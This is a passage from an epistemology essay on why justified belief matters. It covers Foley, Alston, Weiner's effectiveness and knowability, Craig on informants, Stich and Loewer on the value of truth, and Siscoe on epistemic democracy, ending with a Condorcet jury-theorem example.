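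On this view, Hugo was rational if he would have been satisfied with his interviews after careful reflection. But Ines may have been rational too, if astrology meets her deepest standards. Alston presses this objection with the example of a woman who has far too much confidence in her intuition. She thinks she can tell just by looking at a man that he habitually betrays secrets, and no amount of reflection would change her mind. Her belief can be rational in Foley's sense, and so could a whole set of mostly false beliefs.

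One could reply that most people's deepest standards do favour truth. Alston answers that we should then ask directly whether a person's standards favour truth, rather than asking what she would think of them. A company choosing a senior executive, for example, wants to know what grounds the candidates rely on and how often those grounds lead to the right answer. It learns little from whether they would approve of their own habits. Foley himself wrote that he had no argument that his perspective was intrinsically more important than others.

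The executive example is about judging someone else, though, and Foley's account is more plausible for a person making up her own mind. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from UC Davis, he describes this task as using one's intellectual resources in a way that fits "my own deepest intellectual standards". To deliberately adopt better standards, Hugo would first have had to come to see them as better, and he could judge that only by the standards he already had.

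This explains why a person would follow her own standards even if they are bad, but it doesn't give them much worth apart from truth. Hugo held his interviews to find out who would do the job well. If he had only wanted to avoid criticising himself, lowering his standards would have been easier.

### Going by grounds

A person can't follow the rule "believe what is true" without following some other rule as well. Alston (1993), in *Epistemic Desiderata*, notes that we usually can't just "look and see" whether a belief is true, so we have to assess how strongly our grounds support it. The guidance argument for justification is that someone who wants the truth must therefore rely on her grounds, even when they mislead her.

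Weiner develops the argument by comparing principles for belief with advice. Suppose someone asks how to bowl a strike (knocking down all the pins with one ball).

| Advice | If she does it, will she get a strike? | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knock down all the pins. | Certainly | Only sometimes |
| Hit the right side of the front pin. | Often | More often |
| Aim at the right side of the front pin. | Less often | Always |

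Weiner calls the merit in the second column "effectiveness" and the merit in the third "doability". None of these pieces of advice is better than another in both respects, so each can be worth giving. "Hit the left side of the front pin" is not worth giving, because it is as easy to follow as "hit the right side" but leads to fewer strikes.

For beliefs, effectiveness is how well a principle leads people to truths and away from errors. Weiner replaces doability with what he calls knowability. A principle is completely knowable if the beliefs it requires depend only on the information people have from experience. "Believe what is true" is completely effective but not completely knowable, because two people could have exactly the same experiences in different possible worlds, one where Caesar shaved on the morning he crossed the Rubicon and one where he didn't.

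Weiner then looks for the most effective principle that is completely knowable:

1. Take everyone, actual or possible, who has the same information.
2. A completely knowable principle must give all of them the same verdict on any proposition.
3. It therefore does best by telling them to believe a proposition if it is likely enough to be true for someone picked at random from the group.
4. How likely is enough depends on how bad errors are. If avoiding an error matters three times as much as gaining a truth, the threshold is 3/4.

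The result is the rule "believe what is likely on the information you have", and Weiner holds that a belief is justified when it is likely in this sense. In his example, a woman's watch reads six o'clock, but it stopped fifteen minutes ago. On her information, the watch is probably working, so she is justified in believing, falsely, that it is six.

A reliabilist might tell her to believe only what is supported by methods that are in fact reliable. That principle is more effective, but to follow it she would have to guess whether her watch had stopped. Weiner uses this point against Alston's remark about the truth-seeking game. If only effectiveness mattered, reliability would be better than justification, but truth would be better still, and nobody would need a theory of reliability or justification.

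Weiner is evaluating beliefs here, not the people who hold them. A lazy person and a person who can't understand the evidence may both believe something that goes against it. Only the lazy person deserves criticism, but Weiner thinks their beliefs are equally bad. His argument therefore doesn't assume that people can choose their beliefs or have duties about them. This matters because Alvin Plantinga had argued that philosophers care about internalist justification only because of the old, mistaken idea that people have such duties.

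"Knowable" is a misleading name for Weiner's second merit, because a person may be unable to work out what her information makes likely. Mathematics is an extreme case. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, it is odd whatever anyone has experienced. Under the most effective principle, everyone should believe it, including people who have no idea how to calculate it. Weiner deliberately leaves out limits on reasoning, because he doesn't think being bad at reasoning should make someone's belief better. But ordinary people need advice they can follow, so there is reason to keep some of Foley's emphasis on what a person would accept after careful thought.

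Weiner also leaves open which beliefs a given body of evidence makes likely. Nell thinks the sun is due to stop rising. On his account, she is unjustified only if her evidence really makes another sunrise likely, and he says that settling such questions takes further argument. An experiment can't settle them, because its result would give her new information and so put her in a different group.

On Weiner's account, justification is always connected to truth in one way, because a justified belief is likely to be true given the person's information. This distinguishes Hugo from Ines if Hugo's information in his first year made it likely that careful interviews would work. But this connection doesn't guarantee that either of them would be right more often than chance.

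### Finding a good informant

People also need to decide whose beliefs to rely on. In 1990 Edward Craig proposed that the concept of knowledge exists because it helps people pick out reliable informants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A visitor looking for the station doesn't know the way, so she can't check which passer-by has the right answer. She has to go by signs she can detect. A man walking his dog is more likely to know the way than a man with a suitcase who is turning a map around.

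Craig was writing about knowledge, but his idea can be extended to justification. Having looked, having been there before and having good reasons are signs of a good informant. This would explain why people care about Marta's reasons even after they have seen the dry gorge, since they may want to ask her about it again.

Craig's account does not support the idea that justification is worth having without truth. If people who had looked at the gorge were right no more often than people who hadn't, nobody would have a reason to prefer them as informants. The account also concerns the value of a concept, which can differ from the value of what the concept applies to. The concept of poison, for example, is very useful even though poison is harmful.

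Others think the concept of knowledge has a different purpose. Klemens Kappel, Christoph Kelp and Patrick Rysiew think people use it to mark when they can stop inquiring, and Krista Lawlor thinks speakers use it to give one another assurance. Any of these accounts could be partly true, and on each of them people would have little use for the concept if it had no connection with being right.

### Several merits instead of one

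Foley, Weiner and the reliabilists seem to be praising different things. Alston concluded in 1993 that they were, and that epistemologists should stop looking for a single property called justification. He listed conditions that philosophers had disputed, including these:

- The person bases the belief on good grounds.
- Her grounds make the belief likely to be true.
- She can identify her grounds just by reflecting.
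- She knows that her grounds are good.
- The belief fits with the rest of what she believes.

Alston pointed out that both sides in these disputes agree that such conditions are good to satisfy. They disagree only about which ones justification requires, and he argued that this question has no single answer, because there is no definition of justification, or set of clear examples, that everyone accepts. Alston himself was torn about whether a demon's victims are justified, since they have the same grounds as everyone else but fail badly at reaching the truth. He took this as a sign that "justified" mixes together at least two different merits.

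On this proposal, Hugo's predictions had some merits and lacked others, and there is no further question of whether they were really justified. Alston still valued some merits more than others. He thought believing on evidence one would approve of after reflection was "not wholly without value" but clearly worth less than believing on evidence that makes the belief likely to be true.

Alston thought the kind of merit Foley described could be central only if people had to evaluate their beliefs by reflection alone. Some philosophers accept this restriction because it seems circular to use perception to show that perception is reliable. Alston replied that it is just as circular to use reflection to defend reflection.

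Richard Feldman, reviewing Alston's 2005 book *Beyond "Justification"* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggested that philosophers may disagree about justification because it is a hard problem. He also wondered whether Alston's argument would apply equally to other philosophical disputes. For instance, people disagree about what justice is and about many examples of it, but it doesn't follow that they are talking about different things.

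Feldman also questioned whether truth could explain all of Alston's merits. Ingrid based her belief about the neighbourhood on seeing a black cat, but the belief is no less likely to be true than if she had used her evidence. If using her evidence would still have been better, Feldman argued, something other than truth must matter. Alston's 1989 paper suggests the answer that we also care about people's habits, since a person who goes by black cats will often be wrong about other neighbourhoods. But this answer explains the value of good grounds by their effect on Ingrid's other beliefs, as many replies to the swamping problem do.

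*Alston, Aristotle, and Epistemic Normativity* (2022) raises a related objection, that if every merit has to be judged by its relation to truth, epistemology has a single criterion again. This seems a fair description of Alston's view, but he could accept it, because there can be several ways of serving one goal, just as diet, exercise and sleep all serve health.

### Whether to want true beliefs

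All these answers assume that people have reason to want true beliefs. Stich (1991), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, denies that true beliefs are especially worth wanting. He imagines a genie who offers people one change to their reasoning that would give them more justified beliefs, and another that would give them more true ones. Stich thinks most people would not find either offer especially tempting once they saw clearly what it involved.

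Stich's argument about justification starts from Goldman's old definition of it as reliability in normal worlds. We could choose different worlds, or change other parts of the definition, and get any number of similar properties. Stich calls one of them JUSTIFIED*. He thinks people ended up with the ordinary notion by historical accident, so he sees no reason to prefer justified beliefs to JUSTIFIED* ones.

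Stich argues the same way about truth. If beliefs are states of the brain, they are true or false only given some way of matching their parts with things in the world. The usual way matches "water" with H₂O. Another would match it with either H₂O or a different liquid, XYZ. The belief that Thales drank water would then be TRUE* if he drank either one. Stich thinks the usual way of matching is largely an accident too.

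If truth is worth wanting, the argument about justification is easy to answer, because people can prefer whichever of the two notions leads to more truth. They might have to give up the ordinary notion, as Hugo should give up his interviews, but they would have a reason for their choice.

Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, argues that truth is worth wanting, using one of Stich's examples. Harry's flight leaves at eight and will crash. He wrongly believes that it leaves at nine, so he misses it and survives. Stich concludes that Harry would have been worse off with a true belief. Loewer replies that a good bet can still lose, and calculates whether Harry should want to know the departure time. The table gives each outcome's value to Harry.

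| | Leaves at eight and crashes (chance 0.01) | Leaves at eight safely (0.49) | Leaves at nine (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry sets out at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harry sets out at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 |

With no further information, he should set out at seven, which has an expected value of 9.9. If he first learns the true departure time, he will set out at seven for an eight o'clock flight and at eight for a nine o'clock one. The expected value rises to

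(0.5 × 9.8) + (0.5 × 11) = 10.4.

If he always believed the wrong time, it would be (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 10) = 9. (Loewer gives 8.9, apparently because of a small error.) Harry should therefore want the truth, even though it has a 1 per cent chance of killing him.

Harry would do even better by believing the truth except when it would put him on a doomed plane, but to follow that policy he would have to find out whether the plane would crash, which means seeking more truth. Seeking the true departure time is a policy he can follow, and it gives him a 99 per cent chance of having the belief that serves him best. This applies the guidance argument to usefulness instead of truth.

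Loewer's calculation uses Harry's own probabilities. Loewer admits that people could, in principle, often be in situations where the truth would harm them, but he argues from ordinary experience that they usually aren't. For example, people who check accurate timetables catch more trains.

The argument also applies only to beliefs that bear on a decision, so it gives nobody a reason to count the grains of sand on a beach or memorise a foreign phone book. Some philosophers think that truth is also worth having for its own sake. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes Alston's claim that people have a "built-in drive" to get to the truth about things that make them curious, but few people are curious about the phone book. The safest claim is that true beliefs are worth having on questions that matter to someone, whether for practical reasons or out of curiosity. Stich's argument doesn't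 refute that claim, and the claim is enough to make good grounds worth seeking on those questions.

### Better-justified voters

Some political philosophers rely on the connection between justification and truth to defend democracy. Siscoe discusses two of them, David Estlund and Hélène Landemore, in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection*. Both think that democracies do better than chance, and better than other systems, at choosing good or just policies. Estlund thinks this is because everyone can share their reasons on equal terms, while Landemore thinks it is because a diverse public brings more ideas and arguments to a problem. As Siscoe reads them, both think public debate gives citizens better-justified beliefs, which lead to better policies.

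Siscoe objects that nobody has shown how justification leads to truth. Estlund and Landemore don't claim that debate guarantees the right answer, so they need a weaker link between debate and truth. One candidate is that debate is a reliable process. Against this, Siscoe imagines a democracy deceived by a demon, where citizens reason together admirably but always make bad choices.

They could say instead that good reasons make a belief probable. Siscoe asks what "probable" means here, since people with the same evidence are right in infinitely many possible worlds and wrong in infinitely many others. Depending on how we group these worlds, those where people are right can seem to far outnumber those where they are wrong, or the reverse. If this is a problem, Weiner has it too, because he has to say how likely a belief is to be true among all possible people with the same information.

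The objection shows that we can't get probabilities just by counting worlds. But the same is true of dice. In an endless series of throws, we could rearrange the results so that half of them seemed to be sixes, yet nobody concludes that the chance of a six is one half.

Siscoe considers the reply that only the actual world matters, and answers that democracy would then be best only in worlds like ours. In a world where God revealed the best policies to priests, the same argument would favour rule by priests. Estlund can rule this out because he requires a form of government to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people would disagree about which priests to trust. Siscoe thinks this makes people's reasons for accepting a government more fundamental than whether it finds the truth.

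A defender of democracy could accept that the argument depends on what the world is like, as the case for smoke alarms does. Estlund and Landemore would then need evidence that public debate improves decisions in real democracies, and the demon example gives no reason to think that it doesn't.

A more practical difficulty is that voters can become better justified individually while their joint decisions get worse. Suppose 1,001 people vote on two policies, and each has an independent 55 per cent chance of choosing the better one. The majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which is an example of a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Then suppose they all sensibly decide to trust the same expert report, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Each voter is now much more likely to be right, but the majority will be wrong whenever the report is, which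 is one time in ten.
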